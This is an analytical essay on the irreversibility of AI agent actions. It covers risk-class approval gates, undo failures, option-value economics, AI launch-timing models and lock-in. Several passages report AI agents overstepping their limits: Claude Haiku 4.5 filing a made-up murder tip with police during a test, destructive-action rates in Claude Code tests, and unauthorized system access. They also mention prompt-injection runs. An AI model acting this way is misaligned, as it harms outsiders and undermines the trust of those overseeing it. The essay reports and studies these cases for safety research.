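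The classifier starts from a base class that reflects the broadest effect a tool can have. It then checks the call's arguments against a list of rules, and the first match can lower the class, for instance when the agent only previews an edit. Each rule has to identify a narrow safe form, because even a database command that starts with "SELECT", which usually just reads data, can call a function that changes it. The classifier puts unknown tools in R4. A saved copy can lower an edit to R1 only if the surrounding system confirms the copy before the edit.

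The classifier passes the class to an approval gate, which by default sends R2, R3 and R4 calls to a person for approval and leaves R0 and R1 calls to existing permissions. The gate also tracks whether the agent has read data during the session. If it has, the gate raises any call that could send data outside to R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Reading a record changes nothing by itself, but the agent could later disclose what it read.

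Waghmare and Sufi applied such a gate to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how often it would interrupt people. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to misdirect the agent. In 29 runs where these attacks succeeded, the researchers could identify the harmful action.

| Gate | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about |
|---|---|---|
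| Asks only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Asks about every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Uses the classes and the session | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The finer classes gave the agent little more freedom than a rule to ask before every write. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without the agent asking permission. All 11 extra harmful actions depend on treating a web visit as a possible disclosure. Nobody knows how often a real user would have refused permission.

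The classes are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving AI-suggested ratings. Of the 148 he rated, he put 67 in a higher class than the registry did, and he kept only one of the 31 R1 tools in R1. This is a serious problem for the scheme because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking first.

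Kang and colleagues score reversibility from 0 to 1 instead of sorting steps into classes. A fully reversible step can score 1, a compensable one loses a fraction set by hand, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and their gate blocks anything below 0.8. Three steps that each lose 15% therefore score 0.85 together and pass, while a single step that loses 25% scores 0.75 and is blocked. This method catches a single irreversible step but ignores losses that add up across steps.

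### A record, a file and an email

Suppose an agent at a small company reads a customer's record (R0), saves a copy of an invoice and changes the amount (R1), then emails the new amount, which is wrong, to the customer (R4). The table gives invented figures in minutes of staff time. In the last three rows, a colleague has meanwhile edited another part of the file.

| When someone notices | What they have to do | Minutes |
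|---|---|---|
| After the read | Nothing | 0 |
| After the edit | Restore the copy | 1 |
| After the colleague's edit | Merge the two versions | 5 |
| After the email | Merge and send a correction | 10 |
| After the customer has paid | Merge, send a correction and refund the difference | 40 |

The agent should ask for approval after it edits the invoice and before it sends the email. A mistake up to that point wastes at most 5 minutes, and the reviewer can see both the finished invoice and the exact message. Asking before the edit as well would mostly protect against losing one minute, and people who have to approve everything will probably stop reading carefully.

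If a one-minute review catches every wrong amount, and these mistakes would otherwise be found only after payment, each mistake caught saves 35 minutes. Reviewing every email then saves time overall if more than about one in 35 has a wrong amount. This calculation doesn't work if the email also contains another customer's address, because spending time on it afterwards can't make the recipient forget the address.

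If the customer counts as back to normal after a correction and a refund, the email's weak cost is 35 minutes, 5 for the correction and 30 for the refund. If the refund can fail any number of times before it goes through, the strong cost is unbounded. Under a strict definition that also requires restoring what the customer knew before the email, recovery is impossible.

An agent may also need to correct its actions because the user has changed the instructions. In a method by Zhai and colleagues, the agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse, goes back to just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The tools were simulated, so no real customer received the corrections. The algorithm also undoes or compensates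 for every later action it can, even an email that was still right.

They conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility", and that a better planner cannot remove the cost of compensation. This follows almost directly from how they define their classes. They also suggest that developers add cancellation functions to their tools and that agents leave irreversible steps until last, and this advice doesn't depend on the proof.

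### Why undo fails

Restoring a copy can destroy work other people have done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes had a second writer change it after that, and then compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
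|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the agent undid its action by deleting the table. The database then matched its original state, but the new row was gone. A check that only compares the result with the starting state would count this as a perfect recovery. A reset policy has the same fault when it undoes changes that people have made. With Git, which records versions of code, an undo command that goes back one version removed a colleague's later contribution from the current history and left the agent's own contribution in place.

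Saved copies can also be incomplete. When an agent recorded a new version during a Git merge, the documented undo restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. After closing a browser tab, Waghmare and Sufi could recover unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and they lost text from a richer editor in all three. Reopening a page that had saved only the first edit restored that edit, not the final draft. These were small tests on artificial files, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

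Outsiders may react to an agent's error before anyone corrects it. A customer who has paid the wrong amount needs a refund as well as an apology, and one who has passed the figure on to an accountant may need more than that. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more people have had time to build on it or react to it.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

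The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions". A false tip destroys no data, so a model could easily conclude that the ban on destructive submissions didn't cover it. Waghmare and Sufi's rules would put the form in R4, because it delivers content to outsiders. In an automated test with nobody to approve the submission, the rules would in effect ban it.

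Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and notified the police on October 7. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but in this case it was because the tip was labeled as spam. If a detective had followed it up in July, a correction in October would not have recovered the time spent. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

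### How often agents do damage

Anthropic's figures on destructive actions vary greatly depending on what it counts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives destructive-action rates of 18–25% for that model and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests set in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The testers supplied the beginning of each session, so the rates probably reflect behavior in awkward situations more than in ordinary work.

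Anthropic's monitoring of the model's outputs produced far lower numbers. Fewer than one completion in 10,000 got around a restriction, and fewer than two in a million transferred data without authorization. A rate just below two in a million would still mean nearly 2,000 unauthorized transfers in a billion completions, and a backup can't reverse any of them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems without authorization, and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a useful rate, because many of those sessions may have offered no opportunity for unauthorized access. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. It missed one from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't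 find until at least six months later.

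## The value of waiting before an irreversible decision

An agent that asks for approval before it emails a customer loses a minute but may avoid a mistake it can't undo. Economists have formulas for the value of such a delay. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors irreversible projects too much because it replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages, as if nobody would learn anything before the next decision.

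### Developing a piece of land

Suppose the owner of wild land can develop it now, develop it later or leave it alone. Developing now gains 2 in the first period. In the second period, developed land yields +10 or −10 with equal chances, and undeveloped land yields 0. Development is irreversible, so an owner who develops now has to take whichever second-period result occurs. An owner who waits gives up the 2 but can still choose whether to develop in the second period.

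develop now = 2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 2

wait without learning = 0 + max(0, ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10)) = 0

wait with learning = 0 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

If no news will arrive, the owner should develop now, since the expected payoff is 2, compared with 0 for not developing. If research will reveal the second-period result in time, the owner should wait and develop only if the result is good, for an expected payoff of 5.

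Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a general version of this argument. Let B₀ and B₁ be the uncertain second-period benefits of undeveloped and developed land. Learning raises the value of waiting by

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The value of being able to learn before choosing can't be negative, because choosing after the news is never worse on average than choosing before it. Learning adds nothing to the value of developing now, because developing leaves no later choice to improve. In an all-or-nothing decision, the prospect of learning can therefore change the best choice from developing to waiting, but never the reverse. This result holds even if the owner isn't averse to risk, but it assumes that the news arrives whether or not the owner develops.

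Fisher and Hanemann apply the formula to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to create a perennial crop, but clearing the area would have destroyed it. Using partly invented figures, they estimate expected future benefits of $3.11 billion from developing the area and $0.76 billion from preserving it. The chance to learn more before deciding is still worth $0.33 billion, so development should go ahead only if its *current* benefits exceed those of preservation by at least that much. An analyst who considered only the average future benefits would approve development if its current benefits were even slightly larger.

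### Three measures of what waiting adds

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of waiting if the owner learns in the meantime, minus the value of waiting if the owner doesn't. For the land, it is 5 − 0 = 5.

A second measure comes from the theory of real options, which treats an investment opportunity like a financial call option, the right but not the duty to buy something at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this approach in a 1994 book. Their option value is the difference between what an owner can get if able to wait and learn and what the owner can get if forced to develop now or never. The first amount is 5 and the second is 2, so the option value is 3.

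The ordinary value of information is how much better the owner can do with learning than without it, when the owner can delay in both cases. It is also 5 − 2 = 3.

| Measure | Comparison | Immediate gain of 2 | Immediate gain of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with learning, against waiting without it | 5 | 5 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | Best plan with delay and learning, against now or never | 3 | 0 |
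| Value of information | Best plan with learning, against best plan without it | 3 | 0 |
| Net advantage of waiting | Waiting with learning, against developing now | 3 | −1 |

The quasi-option value is larger because it is calculated on the assumption that the owner waits. If no news were expected, the owner would have developed the land and received 2, so the news improves the outcome by only 3.

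The other two measures are equal here only because delaying without learning is worth nothing. Suppose instead that developing now costs 1 in the first period, and that developed land yields +10 or −6 in the second. Developing now is worth 1, waiting without learning is worth 2 (the owner saves the initial cost and develops later), and waiting with learning is worth 5. The quasi-option value and the value of information are both 3, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is 4, because it also includes the gain of 1 from delaying without learning.

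Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, states that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information and at least as large. Quasi-option value is the amount that news adds to the value of waiting. An owner who would have waited anyway gains all of that amount, one who switches from developing to waiting gains at most that amount, and one who develops regardless gains nothing.

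*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calls this bound a mistake, but it equates the value of information with the Dixit-Pindyck value. The example with an initial cost shows that the Dixit-Pindyck value of 4 exceeds the quasi-option value of 3, while the value of information, as Fisher and Hanemann define it, does not exceed it.

A similar confusion arose over whether the two option values are the same. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they are, which would have let environmental economists borrow results from finance. His proof cancels the first-period terms, which works only if the owner would wait both with and without learning. The land owner does not meet this condition, and the two values are 5 and 3. According to *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), Mensink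 and Requate corrected the claim in 2005.

Traeger also gives a decision rule that uses quasi-option value correctly:

develop now if net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

Net present value is the value of developing now relative to never developing. Simple option value is what the owner gains from being able to develop later, even if they learn nothing in the meantime. Under the rule, the owner of the land should wait, because 2 is less than 5 + 0.

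Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today and will sell for either 100 or 300 from next year on, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600, building next year regardless of the price is worth 545, and building next year only if the price rises is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227. Someone who compared 600 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly build now, because the simple option value of 545 should first be added to the 227.

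The finance paper concludes that the quasi-option value has little practical use, because it can't settle a decision by itself and doesn't change when a project's current benefits change. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use, since a positive value means "wait". But he thinks the other two values are more informative, because they separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of delay alone. That separation seems useful for a planner deciding whether to pay for research.

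### When to act at once

If the immediate gain from developing the land is 6 instead of 2, developing now is worth 6 and waiting to learn more is still worth 5. The owner should develop now, even though development is irreversible and new information is coming. Arrow and Fisher wrote that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

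The quasi-option value is 5 in this case too, but the net advantage of waiting is −1. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found in *Quasi-Option Value* that the economist A. Myrick Freeman had confused these two quantities, which led him to conclude that quasi-option value could be negative.

Waiting is also worth less if the information may not arrive. If acting now gains 2 and the research has a probability p of succeeding in time, waiting is worth 5p, so the owner should wait only if p is above 40%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out more generally that delay gains nothing if nobody can obtain the missing information. Anyone who calls for more time because the future is uncertain therefore also needs to explain what people will find out, and by when.

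### Does learning always favor less commitment?

In the all-or-nothing case, the prospect of learning can only reduce irreversible commitment. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It is harder to establish when the owner can develop any share of the land and the benefits don't rise in proportion to that share.

The economist Larry Epstein published a test for such cases in 1980, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, restate. Let x be the amount of development now and π the probabilities the owner will assign to the possible outcomes after hearing the news. J(x, π) is the most the owner can then expect from the second period. The test looks at the slope of J in x, which is the effect of a little more development now on what the owner can get later. Under some technical assumptions:

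- If this slope is a concave function of π (one that bends downward), better information never raises the best x.
- If the slope is a convex function of π (one that bends upward), better information never lowers the best x.

The reason is that better information spreads out the beliefs the owner might later hold. This lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one.

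The land example passes the test. Let q be the probability of +10 after the news. If q is above ½, the owner will develop everything in the second period anyway, so developing more now doesn't change the second period and the slope is 0. If q is below ½, the owner will regret each unit already developed, and the slope is 20q − 10. The slope is therefore a concave function of q. Without news, q stays at ½ and the slope is 0, so developing one more unit now gains 2. With full news, q becomes 0 or 1 and the slope becomes −10 or 0, which averages −5, so developing one more unit now loses 3 on average.

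Epstein's clearest exception concerns saving. A person divides wealth among three periods. Savings earn a known return in the first period and an uncertain one in the second, and the person learns the uncertain return at the start of the second period. Consumption is irreversible because nobody can save money they have already spent, so the irreversibility effect would mean that the prospect of learning increases saving.

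The prospect of learning raises first-period saving if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. This elasticity measures how willing someone is to have more consumption in one period and less in another. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, starting wealth is 100, first-period savings earn nothing, and second-period savings are equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. Without discounting, the person should save about 71.1 in the first period if they won't learn the return before choosing their second-period savings, and about 70.3 if they will. Knowing the return lets them use their savings better later, and someone who wants steady consumption takes part of that benefit in advance by spending more now.

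Narain and colleagues argue that such exceptions are rarer than economists had thought. Other researchers had described their conditions for the irreversibility effect as both necessary and sufficient, but Narain and colleagues show that two well-known conditions are only sufficient, so the effect may still hold when one of them fails. They take a numerical example in which the effect had not held and change one benefit function slightly. The effect then holds, although the supposedly necessary condition still fails.

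Narain and colleagues also reinterpret another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer, which Epstein took as a failure of the effect. But having fewer machines lets the firm vary its output more if workers can easily replace machines, and less if they can't. Narain and colleagues prove that, for a standard family of production functions, the prospect of learning moves the firm toward the more flexible choice in both cases. They measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can reach instead of the range of actions open to it, a change much like the one from reachability to attainable utility.

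Oddly shaped benefit functions and the savings problem remain real exceptions. In simulations that varied risk aversion separately from the elasticity, the savings exception appeared only when the elasticity was below 1, regardless of risk aversion. Narain and colleagues consider both exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. That is easier to accept for the benefit functions than for saving, because wanting fairly steady consumption is not unusual.

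### When both choices are irreversible

Many economists took the irreversibility effect to mean that the prospect of better climate science is a reason to cut emissions *more* today. But *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) proves that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his results can't show whether the effect applies to warming. The paper derives a different condition under which it does. One complication is that past emissions keep doing damage as well as limiting later choices, whereas in the land example the earlier decision only limits later choices.

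Cutting emissions can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyzes the resulting conflict. A country may want to emit less now in case the damage turns out to be permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control in case it can't recover money spent on equipment it turns out not to need.

Suppose a country can build clean equipment now or next period. Either way, the equipment has a sunk cost of 10 and stops all emissions once built. Climate change is equally likely to prove severe or mild. If it is severe, this period's emissions do permanent damage worth L, and next period's do damage worth another 30. If it is mild, emissions do no damage. The table shows expected total costs.

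| Permanent damage from this period's emissions (L) | Build now | Wait, no learning | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 16 | 10 | 18 | 13 |

Without learning, the country should build now in all three cases, because it would build next period anyway. With learning, it should wait if L is below 10 and build now if L is above 10. So when L is 4, the prospect of better science is a reason to emit *more* today, even though some of the damage may be permanent. The land example gave a clear answer because only one of the owner's two choices was irreversible.

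### When only acting brings information

The owner of the land could learn while leaving it untouched, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call the first case independent learning and the second dependent learning. They agree with Freeman that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development now.

Suppose that the owner finds out the land's second-period value only by developing a share s of it. The share brings in 2s at once, its second-period result averages zero, and the owner develops the rest only after good news:

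value = 2s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 3s

If developing any share of the land, however small, reveals the answer, the owner should develop the smallest possible plot, and this plan is worth almost 5. If the owner has to develop a tenth of the land to learn the answer, the plan is worth 4.7. If only full development reveals the answer, the owner learns it too late to use it, and the value stays at the original 2.

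The best share to develop can also lie between none and all of the land. If the chance of learning the answer equals the square root of the share developed, the owner should develop about 53% of the land, which is worth about 2.8. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that the right policy depends on how much development it takes to produce the information. They also doubt that learning typically depends on development in environmental decisions, because the usual uncertainty is about what development would destroy, and biologists can study a plant without clearing its habitat.

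The value of waiting is less obvious for AI. Researchers can learn about some of a system's dangers in a laboratory, but others may appear only when many people use it. Formal models of AI timing differ sharply in their assumptions about how much can be learned before wide use.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the logic of the land example to a whole economy. A new technology such as generative AI becomes available to every sector and improves faster than the old one. It may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster in the model. If the disaster comes, sectors that use the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its power, and some can't switch back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes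 clear that they harm learning.

For a technology that suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are what the sector produces with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the current gain from adopting. On the right, μ is the present probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss to a sector that gets stuck, and it contains the damage δ (as a multiple of the new technology's output), the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates g_O and g_N. The model's case for delay comes entirely from irreversibility, because if η were zero, every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one.

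Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to occur, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman combine these figures with a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, a 4% discount rate, 2% growth for the old technology and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Their formula then gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted the technology.

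| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the better technology should spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favors faster adoption.

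The size of the effect depends heavily on the gap between growth and the discount rate. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows at 2.6%, but 500 if it grows at 3.8%. The model also starts with two equally productive technologies, so early users gain little, and waiting forgoes less than it would if the new technology were already much better. The 40 and 60 years are therefore weak evidence about the right pace for AI, though the argument for gradual adoption is stronger.

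Firms left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, automated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax that differs between sectors can correct both problems:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × N / (ρ − g_N)

Here γ is the part of the damage that the firm itself bears. A uniform tax slows adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date.

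The weakest assumption is that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Even if nobody used it, another year without signs of danger would count as evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that learning from use could justify early experiments in a few sectors, like the small test plot in the land example. They also assume that society is neutral about risk, and they note that the results of a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI may cause extinction, depend heavily on risk aversion.

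### When delay costs lives

A landowner who waits before making an irreversible decision loses some income. In some models of AI timing, people die during the wait, so the delay is also partly irreversible.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching a superintelligent system against the other catastrophes that could strike while humanity waits. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk from everything else. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, another year of safety work is worth it only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1% of its present level. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk,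 so spreading safety techniques might encourage some of them to launch earlier.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the case of people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever

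(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

A second version lets safety work reduce the danger over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

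t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the logarithm is negative. The table applies this formula.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

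If the launch is delayed, the risk that remains at the best moment to launch is (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). This is about 3% if safety work halves the risk every year, 19% if it cuts the risk by a tenth every year, and 69% if it cuts the risk by a hundredth. In the model, slower safety progress therefore means launching at a higher risk, because each extra year of waiting reduces the risk so little.

These figures depend on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall from 97% to 33%. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would rise from 8 months to almost 11 years. Discounting future years of life at 3% raises that delay from 8 months to only 2.6 years. Bostrom also finds that risk aversion favors waiting longer, while a large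 improvement in the quality of life favors launching sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favors launching sooner, because people who are old or ill have less time to wait.

### Learning during the delay

In the Bostrom models discussed so far, waiting lowers the danger at a known rate, and nobody learns anything unexpected. His version with safety tests adds learning, which gives waiting something like quasi-option value. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They give equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures. Testing increased expected welfare in the scenarios he tried, sometimes through an earlier launch and sometimes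 through a safer one. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. For many parameter values, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Like the owner's test plot, building the system provides information that waiting beforehand would not. The plan assumes that developers can build and test the system without taking the irreversible step. But testing an AI system can have effects outside the company that runs the test, as it did when an automated test produced the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

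Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. In the forum version, he says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing the risk of extinction, but left it out for length. This omission is large because extinction would also remove every choice that later generations could have made. He argued in 2003 that, if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

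Even if we ignore future people, average life expectancy is a questionable guide. Bostrom notes that one can read the risk of doom as the expected share of the population that dies. The same arithmetic would justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and gave the other four 1,400 years each. Many people who would consider a risky operation for themselves would refuse to impose that outcome on others. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since nobody could opt out of the launch the way a patient can decline an operation.

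In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has more reason to hurry under the model than most people do, but he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging medicine from another source could justify delaying AI for much longer. If people came to expect a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might be no worse for them than waiting less than 10 years is now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his conclusion depends on it.

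He also warns against reading the models as support for any particular policy, since a real pause could do harm that the models leave out. It could move development into secret or military projects, or come so early that people refuse a later pause when it would help more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously abrupt once it ended. A leading company that paused to run more tests until its competitors caught up would create fewer of these problems. An international ban would be harder to evade, but it would also be harder to end.

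A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. People might put off the launch each time the date came near. Or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, because by the time those decades had passed, others with the same preference would have replaced them.

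## How values or institutions could become permanent

A pause in AI development that nobody ever ended would be permanent, even though the people in charge could end it at any time. A constitution, a state religion or the values of a ruling group could become permanent in the same way. Writers on the long-term future call such outcomes "lock-in", but they disagree on whether the term should mean that change is impossible or only that it won't happen.

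### Two ways to define lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord, in the 2020 book *The Precipice*, uses "lock-in" for a point after which it is almost impossible to change key aspects of a civilization's future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, avoid this definition because it requires deciding what someone *can* do, which is hard to say of, for instance, an AI system built to dislike a certain change. They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if

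- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability.

In a "global value lock-in", the feature locked in is the set of values that powerful actors hold. Human extinction also counts as lock-in. The definition uses the uncertainty of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations, so getting a good forecast doesn't itself lock anything in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first guess from one that has thought for a long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

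The philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition available but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", the title of a 2025 Forethought paper, to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, but in some of the cases that worry him most, rulers shape a society and keep it that way indefinitely even though they could reform it. Reachability misses these cases because change remains possible, just as it missed the case of the robot's owner who had glue but chose not to use it.

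MacAskill also wants to include cases where little stays the same. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence, its government might change dramatically over the centuries, but which country had won could still affect how good the future turned out to be.

An effect counts as persistent path dependence only if it could easily not have happened, is likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. Most of the dispute is about the last condition.

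### How small events get stuck

Economists have studied a milder kind of path dependence since the 1980s. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more useful as more drivers choose it, an effect economists call increasing returns. A small early lead, perhaps caused by a dog running into the road, grows until everyone drives on the same side.

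The simplest model of such a process is an urn. In the standard version, which Page calls the Polya process in *Path Dependence* (2006), the urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same color, and repeats this forever. The first draw moves the maroon share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 1,000 evenly split balls, a draw moves the share by only about 0.05 percentage points. The share therefore settles, and at the start every final share is equally likely. A large change becomes extremely unlikely but never impossible, since brown could still come up a thousand times in a row.

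*Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies urns in which the chance of adding a color can differ from its present share. Suppose someone draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of the color that came up more often. If the urn is 60% maroon, the chance of adding maroon is about 65%. Leads therefore tend to grow, and one color eventually makes up almost the whole urn, much as drivers in a society settle on one side of the road.

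Arthur's main model is about technologies. Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version in an article also called *Path Dependence*. Before anyone has adopted either technology, half of the adopters would get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half would get 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by 1. If adopters arrive in random order, the lead shifts back and forth until one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead. Everyone then chooses it, because its payoff is higher even for people who would otherwise have preferred the other. On average this takes about 440 adopters.

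The worse technology can win. Suppose that technology A is worth 10 to any adopter at first and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. The first 100 adopters get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 from B. Even so, the next adopter would get 20 from A and only 4 from B. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that foresight can make this worse, because people also choose according to what they expect others to choose.

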